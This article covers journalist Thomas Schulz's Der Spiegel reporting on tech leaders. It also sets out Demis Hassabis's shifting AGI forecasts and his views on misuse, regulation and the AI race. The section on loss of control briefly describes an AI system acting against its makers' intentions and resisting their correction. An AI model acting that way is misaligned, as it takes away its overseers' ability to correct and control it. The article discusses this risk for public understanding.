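# Thomas Schulz's Der Spiegel interviews with Demis Hassabis and other AI leaders

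## Who is Thomas Schulz, and which AI leaders has he interviewed?

Thomas Schulz, born in 1973, is a German journalist and chief reporter of the weekly news magazine Der Spiegel. He joined the magazine in 2001, spent nearly a decade as its correspondent in the United States, and set up its Silicon Valley office. There he covered the companies that now lead in developing artificial intelligence, including Google, which owns Google DeepMind, the laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs.

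Schulz's interviews with AI leaders are much less well documented than his articles and books. No printed question-and-answer interview by Schulz, with Hassabis or any other AI leader, has a confirmed date, title and text. This does not show that the conversations never happened. Schulz also quotes and describes technology executives in his publicly available reporting, which needs to be handled differently from printed interviews.

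### Schulz's career

Schulz studied political science in Frankfurt and, on a Fulbright scholarship, communication in Miami. He was later a visiting scholar at Harvard, working on globalisation. In 2008 he moved to New York to cover Wall Street for Der Spiegel, and so reported on the financial crisis. At the end of 2012 he went to San Francisco to build up the new office. These details come from *Thomas Schulz*, by the speakers' agency Redner & Perspektiven. The publisher's biography in Schulz (2019), *Zukunftsmedizin*, agrees on the main dates. His prizes include the Henri Nannen Prize and the Holtzbrinck Prize for business journalism.

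Schulz has also written several books. *Was Google wirklich will* ("What Google really wants"), published in 2015, reached number one on the German bestseller list, according to the agency Seoul Speakers. *Zukunftsmedizin* ("Future medicine") followed in 2018 and *Projekt Lebensverlängerung* ("Project life extension") in September 2024. Life Summit, a Berlin event that has billed him as a speaker, says in *Thomas Schulz* that he has been on the advisory board of a longevity centre at Toulouse University Hospital since 2024. None of the biographies lists a similar tie to an AI company.

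All of these accounts come from people with a book, a speech or a conference ticket to sell. That matters little for dates and job titles, but more for the claim by Redner & Perspektiven that Schulz had exclusive access to Google, Apple and Facebook, because the agency does not name any executive he interviewed there.

### Hassabis and DeepMind

At 12, Hassabis was the second-best chess player of his age in the world, and he later designed computer games and worked as a neuroscientist (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. According to The Times Magazine, the company's mission is to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Four years later, DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a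 protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. That structure largely determines what a protein does, and working it out in the laboratory can take months or years. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) describe the problem as a fifty-year grand challenge in the introduction to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

### AGI, safety, misuse and loss of control

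Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of thinking tasks that people can. Hassabis told Fortune, in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, that DeepMind set out from the start to build it first. Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed as *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis says AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from April 2025, explains the term more loosely as human-level AI. A system could match people at most office work and still lack some ability that the stricter definition requires, so two executives who predict different years for AGI may still agree about the technology.

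AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through their own behaviour.

Misuse is harm done by people or states who use a working system for bad ends. TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream*, from January 2023, gives the example of researchers who built an AI tool to design new drugs and found that it could easily be repurposed to make deadly chemicals. People also disagree about which uses are bad. Some would call selling AI to armed forces misuse, and others would call it national defence. When Hassabis joined Google, he secured a pledge that the company would never put DeepMind's AI to military or weapons use. TIME reported in 2025 that the pledge had lapsed, and Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to armed forces.

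Loss of control, colloquially called AI "going rogue", is harm done by an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions and that they cannot reliably correct. It can happen without a malicious user. Hassabis explains why he worries about it in a 15-minute video that ChessBase presented in *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026).

The two dangers call for different remedies. Restricting who may use a system helps against misuse, but does little about a system that its own makers cannot correct. In a long interview, it is easy to miss when an executive asked about one danger changes the subject to the other.

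### What Schulz has published

No printed interviews by Schulz with AI leaders have been confirmed so far. The table below instead covers his articles and books, which are in his own prose, with quotations he chose and put in context. He is the only author named for each.

| Date | Title | Form | Language | Subject, and leaders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Digitale Revolution* | E-book | German | How the internet economy changes daily life |
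| 4 March 2015 | *Tomorrowland* | Magazine article | English | Silicon Valley's new elite; Travis Kalanick of Uber |
| 2015 | *Was Google wirklich will* | Book | German | Google's projects, organisation and strategy |
| 2018, paperback 2019 | *Zukunftsmedizin* | Book | German | Technology companies in medicine; Jennifer Doudna, Stéphane Bancel |
| September 2024 | *Projekt Lebensverlängerung* | Book | German | Research on longer, healthier lives |

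*Tomorrowland* (Schulz, 2015), the article in the table, is a portrait rather than a question-and-answer interview. It opens with a hostile description of Kalanick, then head of the ride-hailing company Uber, and his reputation for insulting competitors and mocking customers.

*Zukunftsmedizin* shows how much context a quotation can lose in a book. Early in the introduction, Schulz quotes five people saying that a new era in medicine has begun: the head of the American drug regulator, the director of the Dana-Farber cancer institute, the chief of the drug company Roche, Microsoft's head of research, and Doudna, the co-inventor of the gene-editing tool Crispr. He names only Doudna. Each gets one sentence, without a date, a place or a question. A reader cannot tell whether Schulz heard these words himself or took them from a speech, or what reservations followed. The passage is adequate evidence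 that optimism was widespread among such people, but weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

The same introduction partly supports the claim of access. Schulz describes a party after midnight in a San Francisco hotel suite, with security staff at the door and about 30 guests, including two Nobel laureates and four heads of billion-dollar companies. When a researcher starts writing formulas on the wall and hesitates, a pharmaceutical boss shouts that he will pay for the redecoration. Press offices don't arrange scenes like this, but Schulz doesn't name the guests, so nobody can hold them to anything they said.

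Hassabis gives many interviews, and another journalist's could easily be misattributed to Schulz. For instance, Ruth Fulterer of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung conducted the German-language interview from February 2023. Der Spiegel's archive should show whether and when Schulz spoke to Hassabis for print.

### How a Spiegel-Gespräch is made

A *Spiegel-Gespräch* is Der Spiegel's long interview, printed as questions and answers. The magazine doesn't use this label for every interview. Issue 29 of 2016 listed a Spiegel-Gespräch with the former minister Jürgen Trittin on its contents page (Der Spiegel, 2016), while issue 7 of that year listed a conversation with the economist Evi Hartmann as an interview (Der Spiegel, 2016).

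In print, the questions appear under the magazine's name rather than the journalist's. When Tuma and Pauly (2010), in *Interview with Der Spiegel*, spoke to Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, they began by asking how he had been sleeping, days after the euro countries had put together a rescue package of over €700 billion. The printed text does not show which of them asked. Interviewers also make comments. In Der Spiegel's *Wer, ich?* (2016), when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people constantly look for proof that they exist, the interviewer offers the example of the compulsive Twitter user who posts every experience. So where Schulz shares a byline, a question can be attributed only to the magazine unless a recording shows that he asked it.

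Journalists usually record the interview, then cut and rearrange the transcript until it reads as a brisk exchange. They send the result to the interviewee, who approves it or asks for changes. This last step, called authorisation (*Autorisierung*), is customary in the German press but not legally required.

The Trichet interview was published within days of the conversation, which took place on Thursday 13 May 2010. The European Central Bank dated the text on its website 15 May. *Interview with Mr Jean-Claude Trichet, President of the European Central Bank*, the copy kept by the Bank for International Settlements, gives 17 May as the day Der Spiegel published it. Trichet's office therefore probably saw the finished text before publication, though an early release by the magazine would also explain the dates.

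Interviewees differ in how much control they get. The extreme case is the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who spoke to Der Spiegel in 1966 on condition that it print nothing until after his death. The interview appeared in 1976. Hachmeister's *Heideggers Testament* gives one chapter to the preparation and another to the conversation and the participants' strategies, which suggests that he sees the interview as a negotiation. German editors have sometimes rebelled against the custom of authorisation. In 2003 the Berlin daily taz printed an interview with Olaf Scholz, then general secretary of the Social Democrats, with every answer blacked out because his side had refused to authorise it.

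English-language magazines also edit interviews. TIME said its 2025 conversation with Hassabis had been "condensed and edited for clarity". Authorisation goes further because it lets the speaker, and often the speaker's press office, help decide the final wording.

Because executives can edit their answers before an authorised interview is printed, the absence of an alarming remark about AI risk proves very little about what they think. A laboratory head might tell the interviewer that a new system frightens him, then change the printed answer to say that it calls for caution, and readers would have no way of knowing. An alarming remark that does appear in print is good evidence of his considered position, since he had the chance to remove it and can hardly dismiss it later as a slip of the tongue.

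It is harder to establish whether the remark was unprompted, because editing can obscure whether the interviewer or the executive raised the subject. Editors may split a long answer by inserting a question, or move an exchange about safety from the end of the conversation to the beginning. A worry that the executive volunteered can then look like a reply, or the reverse. Recordings are more reliable for this. The Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), an interview filmed in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, comes with a list of the questions and the minute at which he answers each, so anyone can hear how he responded.

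Translation can also change an English speaker's words when they appear in a German publication. The English version of Fulterer's interview is a machine translation of the German text, and in its headline Hassabis regrets the inelegance of "speech AI". The German was almost certainly *Sprach-KI*, which can mean speech AI or language AI, and since the interview concerns competition with ChatGPT, he must have meant language AI. An argument that depends on a single word of his, such as "soon", "likely" or "control", needs the original English.

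## What did Hassabis say about AGI, and how did Schulz press him?

No interview of Hassabis by Schulz has been found, so it is not known what Schulz asked or how hard he pressed. Other interviewers, most of them in 2026, have asked Hassabis about AGI, its benefits and its risks. His forecast changed so much that year that a quotation from him means little without its date.

### When he expects AGI

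In May 2023 Hassabis thought AI with human-level intelligence could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). He sounded more cautious in early 2026, when he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that it would take five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

The estimates then got shorter. In April he told Harry Stebbings that there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. In May he said four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and in June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take one. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years, which Dobler (2026) reported in German in *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor*. The fullest account of the October interview is in Chinese, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*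 (2026) by the news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). It gives the same strict definition of AGI that he had used with Stebbings, so he does not seem to have shortened his estimate by loosening the definition.

The early 2026 forecast put AGI in 2031 at the soonest, and the October forecast put it in late 2028 or 2029. Most of that shift had happened by June, when the forecast was three to five years, plus or minus one. That range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2032 and includes the October forecast.

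His reasons for changing his mind are less clear. In early 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning, in which AI keeps learning after its initial training, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. The October account in 澎湃新闻 does not mention continual learning and links the shorter forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun off in 2021 and Hassabis leads. This progress is weak support for a shorter forecast, because specialised software can design drugs without the breadth that his definition of AGI requires.

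### The promised benefits

Hassabis told Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, that the "broad arcs" of DeepMind's founding plan had gone "unbelievably well", as McDowell (2026) reported for the university's business school. He also predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade.

Hassabis expects the public to notice the benefits first in health. The work of Isomorphic Labs is the nearest test of that prediction. According to 澎湃新闻, the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In a February 2026 technical report, it claimed its drug-design platform was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems in predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. It planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, so in October it still had no results from patients. AlphaFold's success in predicting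 protein structures is good evidence that AI can speed up biology, but a drug also has to be safe and work in people, and trials take years.

Hassabis wants to work on the next level of physics with an AGI system and some great human scientists. His timetable is slower for society than for the technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, described a shakeout of 10 or 15 years before the "new golden era of discovery". On a World Economic Forum podcast that also featured Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, Hassabis called the time after AGI "uncharted territory".

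### Misuse, loss of control and the race

In an April 2025 interview with TIME's Billy Perrigo, Hassabis named misuse and the risk from AGI itself as his two main worries. He has since spoken about both. At the Cannes Lions festival, he warned Semafor's Reed Albergotti about biological and nuclear threats. In November 2026, he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, with the investor Reid Hoffman. The headline of 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), a Chinese summary of that conversation, has him calling it frightening. The translator may have made that word stronger, so the headline is weaker evidence than the TIME interview.

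Competition makes both dangers harder to manage, since a company that stops to test a system can fall behind one that doesn't. At Stanford, Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom". He told Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race.

Hassabis also has a commercial reason to stay in the AI race, whatever he thinks of the danger, because he expects his own side to gain from its next phase. In the Stebbings interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He added that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years. The percentage flatters his employer and is impossible to check, because nobody agrees on what counts as a breakthrough.

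How much control Hassabis still has over DeepMind's pace is uncertain. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, now appears to lead the lab, judging by the title of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. That would fit with Hassabis becoming chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in August 2026, but his new title is unconfirmed, and 澎湃新闻 still called him DeepMind's chief executive in October.

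### Regulation

Hassabis wants international rules for AI, and at Cannes he called for an international standards body to test the most advanced systems. But he doubts that governments will cooperate. "Just look at climate," he said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as quoted in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He argued that rules work only if most nations agree to them, and agreement was getting harder. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak because it had no enforceable commitments.

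Voluntary promises have not lasted well either. Google's pledge to Hassabis on military use was gone about ten years later.

In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that governments that legislate before they understand a technology will almost certainly get it wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about systems that change every few months, but it fits badly with his forecast that AGI is two to three years away. On that timeline, a government that waits to understand the technology may still be drafting its law when AGI arrives. In May he had said that society had only a few years left to prepare.

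An international testing body could ease the conflict because it could examine each new system, so legislatures wouldn't have to predict what the system will do. The body would still need the agreement between governments that he saw becoming less likely in Paris.

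## What did other technology leaders tell Schulz, and how did he frame their claims?

Schulz met several technology leaders and discussed intelligent machines with them, mostly before the current AI boom. The best-documented conversations are with Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, and Sebastian Thrun, the German computer scientist who founded the research laboratory Google X. Kurzweil expected computers to outdo people at everything in 2029, and Thrun expected software to take over more and more jobs permanently. Schulz largely accepted their claims about the technology, but he was more sceptical about their power and about whether a few hundred people in California should decide how everyone else lives.

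Both men appear in the March 2015 article *Tomorrowland*, published nine months before OpenAI was founded and six years before Anthropic. In the introduction to *Zukunftsmedizin*, Schulz also mentions conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. He quotes none of the three there, so the introduction is evidence that he met them but not of what they told him about AI.

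### The argument of *Tomorrowland*

Schulz argues that the digital revolution is comparable only to the industrialisation of the 19th century, but is moving much faster. He writes that "just a few hundred people" are driving it, and that politicians seem not to have decided whether to make rules for it or stand aside.

Schulz thinks these technology leaders differ from the oil barons and bankers before them because money is not their main concern. They believe technology improves humanity, and they see regulation as an anachronism. Schulz traces this outlook to the counterculture of the 1960s and to libertarian thinkers. His list of those thinkers oddly includes Noam Chomsky, a socialist, alongside Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek.

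Schulz accepts the industry's central claim that technology advances exponentially. He borrows Kurzweil's illustration that 30 ordinary steps take you 30 metres, but 30 steps that keep doubling take you a billion. He also cites Moore's Law, the rule that computer chips double in power roughly every two years, and says a 2014 processor was 32 million times as powerful as Intel's first chip from 1971. Doubling every two years would give only about three million, while reaching 32 million would require doubling about every 21 months. Long-range forecasts based on such curves deserve distrust because a three-month difference in the doubling time changes the result tenfold.

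Schulz calls faster computers "merely the prerequisite" for advances in robotics, medicine and materials, but says that those fields are exploding too. His evidence for medicine is that sequencing a human genome now takes a few hours and costs $1,000. Cheap sequencing helps researchers, but it doesn't show that cures will arrive at the same rate.

Schulz objects to the industry's wish to write its own rules. He asks whether governments should step in before a digital monopoly takes over, but also whether blocking Uber is as silly as trying to save the horse-drawn wagon. He answers neither question directly. He concludes that politicians as well as technologists must lead the debate about the future, although he describes the political class as often "overstrained and reactionary". He does not propose a law or an agency.

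### Kurzweil and Thrun on intelligent machines

Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" for a moment when accelerating technologies transform human life irreversibly. Schulz writes that the idea may sound like a "pre-pubescent fantasy", and that it turns optimism about technology into a fantasy of redemption. He doesn't say whether he raised these criticisms with Kurzweil. The only remark he quotes from their meeting is Kurzweil's mild comment, "My ideas aren't radical any longer." The more dramatic quotation comes from Kurzweil's book.

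Schulz cites Kurzweil's record in support of the 2029 forecast. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within eight years, and one did in 1997. He also foresaw the importance of the internet and self-driving cars. Schulz says Kurzweil has not always been right but describes none of his wrong predictions, so readers cannot tell how often Kurzweil is right.

Kurzweil's forecast looks better now than it did in 2015. Hassabis's estimate of October 2026 gives about the same date, and in May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", Axios reported. But Kurzweil predicted machines that do everything better than people, which is more than AGI requires.

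Thrun told Schulz that the singularity was a process that had already begun. He did not expect machines to replace everyone, but he thought one person in the right system could already do what had recently taken 100, and he worried about the labour market. His answer was lifelong learning, which his company, Udacity, sold as online courses. Schulz presents this answer as a wish to improve society and doesn't mention that Udacity stood to gain from workers' fear of losing their jobs.

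Schulz's own questions are easiest to see in this part of the article. Asked whether he knew Travis Kalanick of Uber, Thrun said "of course" and added that they all knew each other well, which supports Schulz's picture of a small, connected elite. Thrun also answered "of course" when asked whether they would like to reinvent the state as well. He said that people would at some point have to consider how to make government more efficient and more democratic.

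Thrun said that rules exist to "cement existing structures" and that "we are trying to circumvent them." He thought Kalanick was breaking so many laws that Uber would have had no chance if it had moved a little more slowly. He also complained that everything happens globally while laws are local. Hassabis sees much the same problem, but he wants international rules.

The strongest objection to Thrun in the article comes from Joachim Gauck, then Germany's president. After a dinner in Berlin where Thrun described his vision of the future, Gauck told him, "Mr. Thrun, you make me afraid." Thrun said he understood the fear and its historical background, but wanted people to talk more about the opportunities.

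Nobody in the article discusses misuse of AI or loss of control over it. If computers will be better than people at everything by 2029, could their makers still correct them? By 2015 that question had already reached a wide audience through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Schulz worries instead about jobs, monopolies and individual freedom. On freedom, he cites Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which people voluntarily give up their freedom to a digital company.

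### Thiel on regulation, Gebbia on good intentions

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, told Schulz that computing has advanced quickly because governments have mostly left it alone, while heavy regulation has held back medicine and transport. Schulz calls this a lament that helps explain the appeal of libertarianism, but he does not rebut it. Regulation does slow new medicines, but so does the difficulty of biology, since scientists would struggle to treat a disease they don't understand even without a regulator.

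In a reposted copy of the article, the caption under Thiel's photograph quotes him as saying that he wanted to be part of the revolution. The article itself attributes those words to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, speaking in a television interview.

Schulz is more openly suspicious of Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of the home-rental company Airbnb, than of Kurzweil or Thrun, though Gebbia does not talk about AI in the article. He compares Airbnb's talk of a fairer economy to an organic label that makes a product easier to sell, and says it "may well be just that". He then concludes that only Gebbia's sincerity is certain. This is a weak conclusion, because a founder can be sincere and still run a company that harms people, and Gebbia's sincerity has little bearing on whether cities should let Airbnb ignore their housing rules.

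### What Google's leaders wanted

Schulz's book *Was Google wirklich will*, published the same year, covers Google's ambitions in more detail. The Goodreads blurb describes the company's leaders as firm believers in improving the world through technology who are turning Google into a "Zukunftsmaschine", a machine for making the future. Google's projects included self-driving cars, quantum computers, cancer therapies and robots.

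Schulz described medical devices he had seen in Google's laboratories, and explained the thinking behind them, in DW's *Google co-founders' personal take on biotech* (2015). One was a pill filled with nanoparticles. After a patient swallowed it, the pill would take a measurement inside the body, and a device on the wrist would read the result. Google's researchers hoped to warn of illnesses such as a stroke. They were also working on a contact lens that would measure blood sugar, so that people with diabetes would not need a needle.

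According to Schulz, Google's founders wanted the company to be the most important one for the next 50 or 100 years, and they also wanted to change society. "This is not a PR thing," he told DW, but he added that they wanted to change the world "according to what Larry Page thinks is important."

Schulz said Google's leaders would not choose an illness that affected only a couple of hundred thousand people, because every project had to serve at least a billion people. A public health service might make a similar choice, but voters could object to it, while people with rare diseases had no such influence over Larry Page.

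Verily, the Google sister company that took over the lens project, shelved it in 2018 because sugar levels in tears did not match those in blood reliably enough.

### A promised treatment for Alzheimer's

In *Zukunftsmedizin*, Alexander Schuth, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Denali Therapeutics, told Schulz that effective drugs against Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases were coming within reach. He said, "Die Chance ist endlich da" ("The chance is finally here").

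In the chapter's opening pages, Schulz supports this mostly by citing money and reputations. Schuth and his two co-founders raised about $220 million within days in January 2015. Google, Alaska's state fund and Bill Gates all invested. Gates came to a secret meeting and had the founders explain their technology for two hours. Denali was worth a billion dollars after 390 days, six days faster than Facebook. It had more than 100 researchers and a $2 million spectrometer. Co-founder Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, had become president of Stanford University.

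All this shows that well-informed people thought the bet was worth making. But investors can afford ten failed companies if the eleventh succeeds, so their money doesn't show that a drug will work, which only trials in patients can show.

Schulz does give reasons for doubt. Decades of experiments had brought no breakthrough, and billions in research money had achieved almost nothing. Tessier-Lavigne had overseen thousands of scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech without finding a decisive treatment. The founders hoped that a small company would be faster. It may be, but the obstacle may have been that nobody understood the disease well enough, rather than that organisations were slow.

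In 2023 lecanemab, from two other companies, Eisai and Biogen, became the first drug to win full approval in the United States for slowing Alzheimer's. It slows the decline modestly and doesn't restore lost memory. That same year Tessier-Lavigne resigned as Stanford's president after a panel of scientists found manipulated data in papers from laboratories he had led. The panel did not find that he had manipulated data himself.

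Another promise in the book turned out better. Stéphane Bancel's company Moderna was developing molecules that make the body produce its own medicine, an idea that Schulz says every doctor would have called crazy a few years earlier. Less than three years after the book came out, millions of people were getting Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which works this way. Together, the two cases suggest that such promises shouldn't be judged by how plausible they sound.

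### Was Schulz too close to the people he covered?

The Goodreads blurb praises Schulz's "exclusive" access to Google. That access got him into laboratories that few reporters saw, but such access can also lead journalists to adopt their subjects' worldview.

Thrun told Schulz that he had a list of 20 areas in which he wanted to change people's lives, with traffic safety at the top, and that driver error killed 1.2 million people a year. Schulz comments that the driverless car "has taken care of that item, leaving 19 more". But in 2015 Google's car was still a test vehicle, and people were dying on the roads at the same rate as before.

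In *Zukunftsmedizin*, Schulz writes that progress cannot be stopped and that this is a good thing, much as Thrun had said about technology three years earlier. He says that hope outweighs the warnings about data misuse and overly powerful machines, partly because computers have always made everything cheaper. But health costs rose for decades while hospitals were buying computers, and Schulz himself calls their constant rise the most urgent structural problem of ageing societies. He also claims that health spending makes up the largest part of national output in most countries, but it was less than a fifth even in the United States, which spends the most.

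He also limits the book's claims, explaining that it is about what is coming and why, not which projects or drugs will work in detail. That is reasonable for an overview, but it means that Denali's failure would hardly count against his argument.

But Schulz also describes technology as an instrument of power, and warns that the benefits may go to an educated elite, a few wealthy people or a handful of American corporations. He includes the view of Peter Dabrock, then chair of the German Ethics Council, who was surprised that the challenges ahead were not debated more intensely.

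Schulz also has a good argument for holding that debate early. He writes that people were able to discuss stem-cell therapies for 20 years because the technology developed slowly. If a year now brings what used to take ten, they cannot wait to see how things turn out. Hassabis warns about governments that legislate before they understand a technology, but that only partly answers Schulz, who was asking people to start the discussion.
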